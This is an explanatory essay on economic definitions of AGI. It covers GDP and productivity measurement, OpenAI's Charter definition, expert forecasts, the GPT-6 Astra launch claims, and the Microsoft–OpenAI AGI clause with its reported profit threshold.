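# Economic definitions of AGI and the test of GDP growth

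## What GDP and productivity figures measure

People disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, and part of the disagreement is about economics. AI systems now solve famous mathematical problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but output per hour of work in the United States is growing at an ordinary rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised*, put it 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, and the average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent a year. People who judge by the mathematics may conclude that AGI is here or close, while those who judge by output may agree with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who argued in February 2025 that real AGI would show up as much faster economic growth.

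AGI usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but people disagree about exactly what would count. Some define it by paid work because breadth of ability is hard to test directly, while jobs, wages and output leave records that anyone can check. A few official statistics summarize those records, but most are easy to misread.

### GDP, nominal and real

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Suppose that in the first year on an imaginary island, bakers sell 20,000 loaves at 4 dollars each and barbers sell 1,000 haircuts at 20 dollars each. The bread brings in 80,000 dollars and the haircuts 20,000, so GDP is 100,000 dollars. The island's miller also sold the bakers 30,000 dollars' worth of flour, but statisticians don't add this to GDP because the price of the bread already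 includes it. Likewise, a firm's subscription to an AI service enters GDP through the price of what the firm sells.

Statisticians can also reach GDP from the buyers' side, by adding up consumption (C), investment (I), government purchases (G) and exports (X), and subtracting imports (M):

$$GDP = C + I + G + X - M$$

Suppose the island buys an oven from abroad for 10,000 dollars at the end of the year. The purchase adds 10,000 dollars to both investment and imports, and GDP stays at 100,000 dollars because nobody on the island made the oven. The chips that a country imports for its data centres cancel out in the same way, but the construction work on the buildings counts towards its GDP.

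In the second year the bakers sell 21,000 loaves at 4.12 dollars, and the barbers again sell 1,000 haircuts, now at 20.60. GDP comes to 107,120 dollars, 7.1 per cent more than before. This is nominal growth, which is measured at each year's own prices and so includes inflation. To remove the effect of higher prices, statisticians value the second year's bread and haircuts at the first year's prices, which gives 84,000 plus 20,000, or 104,000 dollars. Real growth is therefore 4 per cent, and inflation of 3 per cent accounts for the rest (1.04 × 1.03 = 1.0712). From here on, "growth" means real growth unless otherwise stated.

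The 4 per cent is an average weighted by spending. Bread output rose by 5 per cent and the number of haircuts did not rise, but islanders spend four times as much on bread, so bread gets four times the weight. Statistical agencies update these weights as prices and spending change. A product can therefore lose weight in the total when its price falls sharply, even if its output is growing fast, while a service that nobody has learned to provide faster can gain weight.

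### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

The islanders worked 4,000 hours in the first year and 4,040 in the second. Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked, so it rose 3 per cent, from 25 dollars an hour to 25.74. For small changes, output growth (4 per cent) is productivity growth (3 per cent) plus growth in hours (1 per cent).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does the same calculation for the United States, counting the hours of employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. Its headline figure covers the "nonfarm business sector", which excludes farms, government and most non-profit organisations, so it may not move with GDP. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output in this sector rose by 2.6 per cent and hours by 0.2 per cent, which gives the 2.4 per cent rise in productivity.

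GDP and output per hour can change by different amounts, which matters for any argument about machines that replace people. If machines took over a tenth of the island's hours and the displaced workers found nothing else to do, the island would produce the same bread and haircuts with nine-tenths of the labour. Labour productivity would rise by 11 per cent and GDP would stay the same. GDP would rise only if the displaced islanders produced something else, or if the machines produced more than the people had. A milder version of this effect appeared in the American figures for the third quarter of 2026, when output grew quickly while hours were unchanged. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggested that the rise in productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while GDP grew strongly.

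Output per hour can rise for two quite different reasons. Workers may have more equipment, or the same workers with the same equipment may get more done. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the second of these: it is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The calculation needs to know how much weight to give to each input, and economists usually take the weights from incomes. Suppose that 60 per cent of the island's income goes to workers as pay (the "labour share") and 40 per cent to the owners of the ovens, and treat the ovens as the island's only capital. The imported oven brought their number from 20 to 21, a rise of 5 per cent. Then:

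$$\text{TFP growth} = 4 - (0.6 \times 1) - (0.4 \times 5) = 1.4 \text{ per cent}$$

That 1.4 per cent is a remainder, not a direct observation. It includes whatever the other terms miss, which could be a better recipe or a better-run bakery, but also a miscounted oven or a wrong price index. The income weights also rest on the assumption that the market pays workers and the owners of machines roughly what each contributes to output.

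Growth in labour productivity, or output per hour, equals TFP growth plus the capital share times the growth of capital per hour. On the island, this is 1.4 + 0.4 × (5 − 1), or 3 per cent, and more than half of it came from the extra oven. Similarly, a country in an investment boom can have strong labour productivity growth while its TFP hardly changes.

### Annualised rates, year-on-year rates and revisions

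Most American headlines about growth report an annualised quarterly rate. This is the growth that a full year would bring if the economy kept up the pace of one quarter for four quarters running. If output rises by a fraction *q* in a quarter, after an adjustment for seasonal patterns, the annualised rate is

$$(1+q)^4 - 1$$

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reported in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* that American GDP grew at an annualised rate of 4.3 per cent in that quarter, which means output was about 1.06 per cent larger than in the quarter before.

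Annualising compounds one quarter's growth over four quarters, so it magnifies anything odd about that quarter, such as a rush of imports or a late government payment. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts annualised growth of 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth. Growth for 2025 as a whole was an unremarkable 2.1 per cent.

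A year-on-year rate compares a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year, so it covers four quarters of change and is much steadier than an annualised quarterly rate. The two rates can differ widely. For the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported productivity growth of 4.9 per cent annualised and 2.4 per cent year on year. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026) gave first estimates of 4.9 and 1.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025.

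International tables mostly instead compare average output in one calendar year with the average in the year before. The choice of measure usually makes little difference, but it can make a large one when growth speeds up or stops in the middle of a year. In its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that Taiwan's GDP would grow by 5.2 per cent in 2026 on the calendar-year measure. The same forecast put output in the last quarter of 2026 at 0.8 per cent below its level in the last quarter of 2025. Both figures are possible because output had climbed so steeply during 2025 that its 2026 average would be higher than its 2025 average even without any further rise.

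Agencies publish first estimates before all the source data are in and correct them later, sometimes by a lot. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth at 3.4 per cent, and the second estimate raised it to 4.3. Annualised productivity growth for the same quarter rose from 3.6 to 4.9 per cent, almost entirely because of the higher output figure. The year-on-year productivity rate rose only from the 2.1 per cent reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4. The revision raised estimated output per hour by about 0.3 per cent, and annualising multiplied that change by four.

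Hours worked, the denominator of productivity, are also revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but left output unchanged, so measured productivity growth rose. The same release raised the annualised figure for the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2 per cent. In December the bureau described the 4.9 per cent growth in the third quarter of 2026 as the highest since 2020, which can hardly be right unless it had lowered the 2025 figure in the meantime. Revisions alone can easily produce a difference of a percentage point between two annualised quarterly growth rates.

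### Doubling times and ordinary growth

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become large differences in the result. At a constant yearly rate *g*, output doubles after

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 2 per cent a year that is 35 years, at 3 per cent about 23, and at 10 per cent a little over 7. Over the 35 years in which an economy growing at 2 per cent doubles, one growing at 10 per cent becomes 28 times as large.

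Growth also stays high only if new gains arrive every year. An invention that doubled what an economy can produce, but led to nothing further, could lift growth from 2 per cent to 10 per cent for about nine years as firms gradually adopted it. Growth would then return to 2 per cent, in an economy twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If the same invention took 35 years to spread, it would add only about two percentage points a year. A growth rate therefore reflects both the size of a gain and the speed at which it arrives, without separating the two.

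The table below shows ordinary rates of yearly growth, in per cent. The figures up to 2025 come from the IMF's April 2026 appendix. The 2026 figures are the IMF's October forecasts, which the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*.

| | World | Advanced economies | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 2008–17 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
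| 2019 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 2020 | −2.7 | −3.9 | −2.1 |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 2022 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

By October the IMF had raised its 2025 figures slightly, to 3.5 per cent for the world and 2.0 per cent for the advanced economies. Growth was high in 2021 mostly because economies were recovering from the pandemic slump of 2020. Excluding those two years, growth has been roughly 1 to 3 per cent a year in the advanced economies and 3 to 4 per cent worldwide.

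The world economy grows faster than the rich economies because poorer countries, many of them still catching up, raise the average. The size of this effect depends on how countries are weighted. The IMF's main figure converts each country's output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and so gives them more weight. On this basis the world economy grew by 3.4 per cent in 2025, compared with 2.9 per cent at market exchange rates. These totals also include growth in population. In the advanced economies, output rose by 1.9 per cent in 2025, while output per person rose by 1.6 per cent.

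All of these growth rates are real, meaning that inflation has already been subtracted. People sometimes subtract it again and conclude that a rich economy growing at 2 per cent is standing still. The table's 3.1 per cent for the world in 2026 is growth in actual goods and services. With the 4.7 per cent inflation that the IMF expected for that year, growth in money terms is nearer 8 per cent.

Growth in output per hour normally falls within a narrower range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that output per hour in American nonfarm business grew by an average of 1.5 per cent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, and by 2.3 per cent a year from then until the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at the lower rate and about 30 years at the higher one.

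## AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Somebody would therefore have to judge how close a system was to meeting the definition. Money later came to depend on the term too, through a contract with Microsoft that at one point tied AGI to a level of profit.

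### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, had made a similar proposal in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers can track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and his answer was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He took his examples from an American jobs listing. A post by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, reproduces 22 of them, including paralegal, computer programmer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide.

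He wanted to pass the test with general-purpose systems that could be taught any of these jobs, much as people are, rather than with thousands of special-purpose machines. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted his goal for practical reasons. They thought that human intelligence was too varied for a fine-grained measure and that a broad goal was the best researchers could agree on.

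*What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the employment test as the hardest of four possible tests, above conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a university degree. No single person could pass the test if it covered a long list of jobs, but the post defends it on the grounds that an unusually able person could probably learn almost any one of them given a lifetime, and a machine with general intelligence should learn much faster.

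Nilsson also softened the test in the same article. He first required machines to perform the jobs, then only to be capable of automating them. MIRI notes that he did this partly because many jobs would disappear for other reasons, as buggy-whip making had. Most later definitions are also about what machines could do, though not always explicitly.

### The wording of the Charter

OpenAI's definition has no list of jobs. It sets a higher standard than Nilsson's, since the systems must outperform people and not merely do the work acceptably. Applying OpenAI's definition would require further decisions about what almost every word in it means.

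The phrase "highly autonomous" leaves unclear how much human involvement is allowed. Suppose a machine drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer spends an hour checking it, where writing it from scratch would have taken five hours. The machine has saved four-fifths of the lawyer's time, but the firm still needs a lawyer for every contract. Aguilera Briones (2026), who proposes a framework for judging definitions of AGI in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that the Charter mentions autonomy without any condition that an outsider could verify.

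"Humans" could mean average adults, typical workers in the occupation, or the best ones. The average adult can't perform surgery, so a machine could outperform that person and still be a bad surgeon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), collects several definitions, including one that compares machines with a typical human and another that compares them with the top professionals in each field. The comparison also depends on which tools the people may use. If accountants can use AI, a machine working alone has to outperform an accountant working with a machine.

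Because the word "systems" is plural, a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one occupation, would arguably satisfy the Charter even if none of them could learn a new job. Nilsson had tried to exclude this case.

Whether a machine outperforms humans at "most" work depends on whether one counts hours, pay or tasks. Suppose a town has two occupations. Carers work a total of 600 hours a week at 20 dollars an hour, and engineers work 400 hours at 60 dollars. A machine that outperforms the engineers at all their work but can't do any caring covers 40 per cent of the hours and 67 per cent of the pay (24,000 of 36,000 dollars). Counting tasks is less reliable, because the result depends on how finely one divides the work. If one splits engineering into fifty tasks and caring into five, the machine does 91 per cent of them. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting by pay, in which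 case badly paid work can count for less than half of the total even when it takes up most of the hours.

Nilsson clearly meant to include physical work. By a rough count, a person could do about eight of his 22 sample jobs entirely at a computer, so an AI without a body could do only about a third of them. OpenAI wrote only "work", without specifying whether that includes physical work. If more than half of all pay went to people working at computers, software alone could meet OpenAI's definition.

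The Charter contains nothing about cost, either. A machine that beats accountants at their own work but costs 10,000 dollars an hour does outperform them, though no firm would use it. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, gives ability and cost separate formulas. If *A* stands for how capable the machines are, the share of tasks they could do is

$$q(A) = 1 - e^{-\beta A}$$

and the cost of having a machine do one unit of work is

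$$m(A) = m_0 e^{-\gamma A}$$

Here *m*₀ is the starting cost, β determines how fast the share rises, and γ determines how fast the cost falls. Suppose that β and γ are both 1 and that machine work starts out 20 times as expensive as human work. When *A* reaches 2.3, machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, but at twice the human wage. The cost falls to the human wage only when *A* is about 3, and by then machines could do 95 per cent of tasks. These numbers are invented, and with a lower starting cost machine work would match the human wage much earlier.

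Firms in Song's model replace workers gradually, even when machines are cheap enough. Feasible automation (work that machines could do at an acceptable cost) can therefore far exceed actual automation (work that they have taken over). Song also derives conclusions about profits from the theory that only human labour creates new value, but the distinction between feasible and actual automation doesn't depend on that theory.

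"Outperform" most naturally refers to ability. A chess program outperforms people at chess even if nobody is playing against it. But as Aguilera Briones points out, it is hard to establish that a machine can do a whole job until somebody gives it the job. Forecasts also depend on how the word is read. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, because the researcher is predicting a capability and the economist is predicting its consequences.

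### When machines make work cheap

Another problem with weighting work by its value is that machines change the value. Suppose all the paid work in an economy is worth 100. Machines take over work worth 60, and its price falls by 90 per cent, so that work is now worth 6. People still do the other 40 at the old price, so the total is now 46. Machines therefore do most of the economically valuable work at the old prices, but only about 13 per cent of it (6 of 46) at the new prices.

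In general, if machines take over a share *s* of the work at old prices, and the price of that work falls by a fraction *d*, their share at new prices is

$$\frac{s(1-d)}{1-sd}$$

If machines take over a share *s* of the old work and the price of that share falls by a fraction *d*, they do more than half of the old work by value at the new prices only if *s* is greater than 1/(2 − *d*). With a 90 per cent fall in price, machines would have to take over about 91 per cent of the old work to pass half. With a 99 per cent fall, they would have to take over about 99 per cent.

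The calculation assumes that people buy the same amount of the cheap work as before. If they buy three times as much, the machines' share is 18 of 58, or 31 per cent. It returns to 60 per cent only if they buy ten times as much.

Old prices are useful for measuring how much of the former economy machines could run, and new prices for measuring what buyers pay for today. OpenAI didn't say which to use. "Economically valuable" most naturally means valuable now, but on that reading machines get further from being AGI as their work gets cheaper. People would also keep moving into work that machines couldn't do, which would stay expensive for that reason.

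### Fixing a date

The obvious solution is to use the list of jobs that existed at a particular date. Aguilera Briones describes one such threshold, common in forecasting and in work on AI risk, as machines that could automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not they are allowed to. If the jobs' weights are also held constant, later price falls and the new jobs people move into don't affect whether the threshold is met.

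Whether a system qualifies as AGI under this definition then depends heavily on which year's jobs are counted. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and machines have since taken over most of that work. Tractors, threshing machines and power looms might come close to qualifying as AGI if they were judged against the jobs of 1800. A list of jobs from 2025 avoids this result only because ordinary machinery had already taken over the older jobs.

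Fixed lists also go out of date. If the paralegal job of 2025 no longer exists in 2035, an examiner would have to reconstruct it to test a machine on it. MIRI suggested using a vocational exam for every job on a standard list, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Examiners could repeat these exams for decades, but the exams mostly cover what a beginner must know before starting, and employers pay for much more than that. A machine that can fill 90 per cent of roles may also do much less than 90 per cent of work, because the remaining tenth could employ a large part of the workforce if it included nurses, teachers and builders.

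### The definitions in expert surveys

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, using two definitions precise enough for people to forecast a date. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions specify details that OpenAI's leaves open, but they set a much higher bar by requiring machines to outperform humans at every task or occupation rather than at most economically valuable work.

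| Definition | How much work | Standard | Cost | Able to do it, or doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | A fraction of listed jobs | Acceptable work | Not given | Able |
| OpenAI Charter | Most, by economic value | Better than humans | Not given | Not given |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers' | Able |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers' | Able |
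| Jobs of 2025 | More than 90 per cent of roles | Not given | Not given | Able |

The median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and for full automation of labor it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues report that a year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164.

The 69-year gap between the two dates is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap in one place to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability, and in another to how the question was framed. Framing is the better explanation, because both questions were about what machines could do, not what firms would have them do. Respondents may have felt that a job involves context and responsibility that no list of tasks includes, or the word "occupation" may have made them think of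 the hardest cases, such as surgeons. The same researchers gave very different dates for two things that are nearly equivalent in theory, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

The dates also reflect opinion from before the AI systems of 2024 to 2026 existed. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the survey the most recent large one of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a new panel of experts in November 2025. The median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but this is a forecast about society and gives no new date for either definition. In early 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, but the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions, so that date isn't directly comparable with 2047.

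### What the definition measures

Aguilera Briones gives the best defence of definitions like OpenAI's, arguing that whatever AGI is, its arrival matters because of its effect on work, so a definition based on work measures what society cares about. A government planning for unemployment needs to know whether machines can do people's jobs, and has little use for a machine's score on a memory test. Paid work also has the advantage that employers chose the tasks because they wanted them done, whereas an AI developer can choose the benchmarks on which its system does well.

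The main objection is that economic value is not a property of a mind. A machine can displace workers through low cost or scale without thinking like them. Self-checkout tills took over much of the cashier's work by passing it to customers, though the tills lack a cashier's intelligence. A machine can also match people at tasks that hardly anyone pays for. Proving famous theorems is a tiny part of the world's paid work, so an AI that did it better than every living mathematician would barely change the total. In the example above, falling prices cut the machines' share from 60 per cent to 13 per cent, although their abilities stayed the same.

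A defender could answer that the definition is about ability, measured against a fixed list of jobs. This removes most of the objection, because prices and firms' decisions no longer matter, but it also removes much of the case for the definition. Machines could meet it while everyone on the list kept their job, because of licensing laws or because customers preferred people. The definition then becomes a very broad test of ability, with tasks taken from the labour market. A government would learn more about society from actual automation, but automation is weaker evidence of what the machines can do.

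Aguilera Briones gave the Charter definition the middle grade, "partial", on all five criteria: whether it can be tested, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies the comparison with humans, and keeps a stable meaning over time. Aguilera Briones then used several families of definitions to judge the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Definitions based on performance at selected tasks could support the claim, but those based on a full range of mental abilities did not. Economic definitions left the claim undecided without evidence that machines were replacing labour on a broad scale.

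That verdict rests on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and one person did all the scoring. It may also rest on a stricter standard than necessary. If the Charter is about ability, replacement of workers is not the only relevant evidence. A blind comparison of machines with experienced workers, across a representative sample of occupations, would be direct evidence even if nobody lost a job, and some benchmarks of real work attempt something like this.

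### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces.

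It isn't clear which definition he had in mind, and journalists supplied different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the Charter. Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system able to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, a much stricter test than "most". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gave the definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work. OpenAI itself had been giving the idea less prominence. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the Charter with newer principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, which focus more on AI as a tool already changing work and education.

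To support the claim under the Charter's wording, OpenAI would have needed to name a set of occupations that made up more than half of paid work, by hours or by pay, at a stated date. It would then have needed to show that Astra, with little supervision, outperforms the people who do those jobs. If physical work counts toward the total, the set would have had to include some of it or pass half with other work alone. A comparison of costs would have helped, though the Charter doesn't strictly require one.

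OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with scores of 98 per cent on very hard mathematics problems, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar situations, and 100 per cent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The ARC-AGI-3 score depended on extra tools around the model, and Astra scored 66 per cent with the test's standard set-up. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48 per cent. Astra therefore beat the average tester even with the standard set-up, but the test consists of puzzles, which are not work that people are paid to do.

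Astra's ability to operate a computer is closer to paid work. In demonstrations it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, and OpenAI reported that it could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Franzen reports that it scored 72.6 per cent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model. This is a considerable improvement, but over another model rather than over human workers. OpenAI's published cost per completed software task, about 57 per cent lower than the predecessor's, is also a comparison between models. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers from the following week, OpenAI called the model state of the art in professional work, which again ranks it against other models.

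OpenAI has its own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic noticed that it was missing from the launch materials. A good score would have been the most relevant number OpenAI could have offered, though it would not have settled the matter, since no benchmark covers most of the economy.

Only a limited set of organisations had access to Astra on launch day, so nobody could have expected evidence of actual automation by then. Anyone who thinks the Charter requires actual automation would have had to reject Brockman's claim at that point, however good the model was. The launch evidence could not settle the claim for those who think the Charter is about ability, because OpenAI had not compared Astra with people across the range of paid work.

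## AGI as a level of profit

Brockman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, but his claim had no known effect on OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft, a major shareholder. A year earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights depended on whether AGI existed, and for part of that time the test for AGI reportedly included a level of profit.

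### The AGI clause

The arrangement began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed capital for computing power but didn't want to change its focus by building a product, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". According to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms did not cover AGI, and the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when the company had reached it.

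The 2019 announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract used a different definition, which became public only in 2026, through Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (The Verge, 2026), the contract repeats the Charter almost word for word but refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular, so a collection of narrow programs would not have counted. The definition includes no sum of money.

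The clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money and still keep control of the technology it cared about most. Microsoft got everything short of AGI, which in 2019 looked like all that OpenAI would produce. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

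The clause became harder to ignore as the models improved. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, and that observers thought OpenAI might use its sole power to do so as leverage. By early 2026 OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, and Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that these payments would essentially have ended with AGI. The payments therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

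### The 100-billion-dollar threshold

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 contained a financial test. Willison (2026) quotes the main passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put the total at about $100 billion. The Decoder's summary of the same report adds that the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

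The 100 billion dollar figure makes more sense as an investment term than as an estimate of what a machine with human abilities would earn. OpenAI was then a "capped-profit" company, which limited how much its investors could receive. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a return of 92 billion dollars on about 13 billion. If both figures come from the same terms, Microsoft's share made up most of the 100 billion. The threshold would then have protected investors, since OpenAI couldn't cut them off by declaring AGI before its technology could earn enough to pay them.

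According to a board memo that California Insider describes, Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, plus inflation, until OpenAI met it. Four such increases would raise a target of 92 billion dollars to 191 billion even without inflation. If the AGI threshold rose at the same rate, an unchanged system could qualify one year and fall short the next.

All of this comes from press reports and court documents. The companies' 2019, 2025 and 2026 announcements about the partnership contain no profit threshold.

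### The end of the clause

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not list the panel's members or its criteria. OpenAI could no longer end the revenue share alone, and Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI, so Microsoft stood to lose much less from a declaration than before.

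By then the contractual meaning of AGI had little to do with how people at OpenAI used the word. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and people hadn't really noticed. Yet in a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that the revenue share, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't give the definition, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether it included the profit threshold.

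Two months later the companies amended the deal again. The terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April do not contain the word AGI.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Exclusive until AGI; runs through 2032 and includes later models | Not exclusive; runs through 2032 |
| Microsoft's licence for confidential research methods | Ends when the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever comes first | No mention |
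| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| Who decides | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies it | No mention |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The published terms support this reading for the payments and the main licence, which now have fixed end dates, but leave some doubt about the research licence. The full contract isn't public.

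AGI may still matter in another deal. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion fundraising round could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer made deals that would end when AGI arrived, because AGI was close.

### What a profit threshold can measure

Profit is an attractive test because accountants can measure it. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers take on the cost of disasters such as hurricanes in exchange for payments. Early bonds had vague conditions, and one reinsurer fought its bondholders for five years over what the bonds covered after a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds use conditions that are easier to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. A storm can destroy a town without passing the instrument that measures the wind, but the parties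 accept this mismatch because it helps them avoid disputes. A profit threshold could be useful in a contract for the same reason, even if it is a bad definition of AGI.

The reported wording loses much of this advantage because it refers to the *ability* to generate profit. An auditor can check what OpenAI earned last year, but not what its systems could have earned at different prices or with weaker rivals. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, also ask what it means for an AI to "generate" profit. If it is enough to subtract a product's costs from its income, they argue, reaching the threshold is only a matter of time. A profitable product would eventually pass it even if it never improved.

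Companies without AGI already earn such sums. Microsoft's annual report shows net income of about 102 billion dollars for the year to June 2025. The threshold was also reportedly a running total with no deadline, so a firm that made 10 billion dollars a year would reach it in ten years.

A defender of the clause could reply that profit was meant to be necessary but not sufficient. If The Decoder's summary is right, the systems also had to outperform people, which Microsoft's office software does not. This answers the Microsoft example, but it makes the clause harder to defend in the opposite case, where a system outperforms people at most work but earns its maker very little.

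### Value created and value captured

Suppose an AI can draft a contract for which a client would pay up to 500 dollars, and running the AI costs 5 dollars. Each contract then creates 495 dollars of value, whatever the price. The price only determines who gets it. If *v* is the most the client would pay, *c* the running cost and *p* the price, then

$$v - c = (v - p) + (p - c)$$

The first bracket is the client's gain and the second is the maker's. If only one company has such an AI and charges 400 dollars, it gains 395 dollars and the client gains 100. If several companies offer equally good systems, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the running cost. At 5.50 dollars, the client gains 494.50 dollars and the maker gains 50 cents. The maker would then have to sell 200 billion contracts to make 100 billion dollars, before paying for the AI's training.

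The AI is equally capable in both cases. In practice, better or more convenient products can keep their prices above cost for years, so competition rarely goes this far. But *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, an innovation would have to create about 4.5 trillion dollars of value to earn its makers 100 billion. A profit threshold leaves out everything that users gain, while official output figures may miss part of it.

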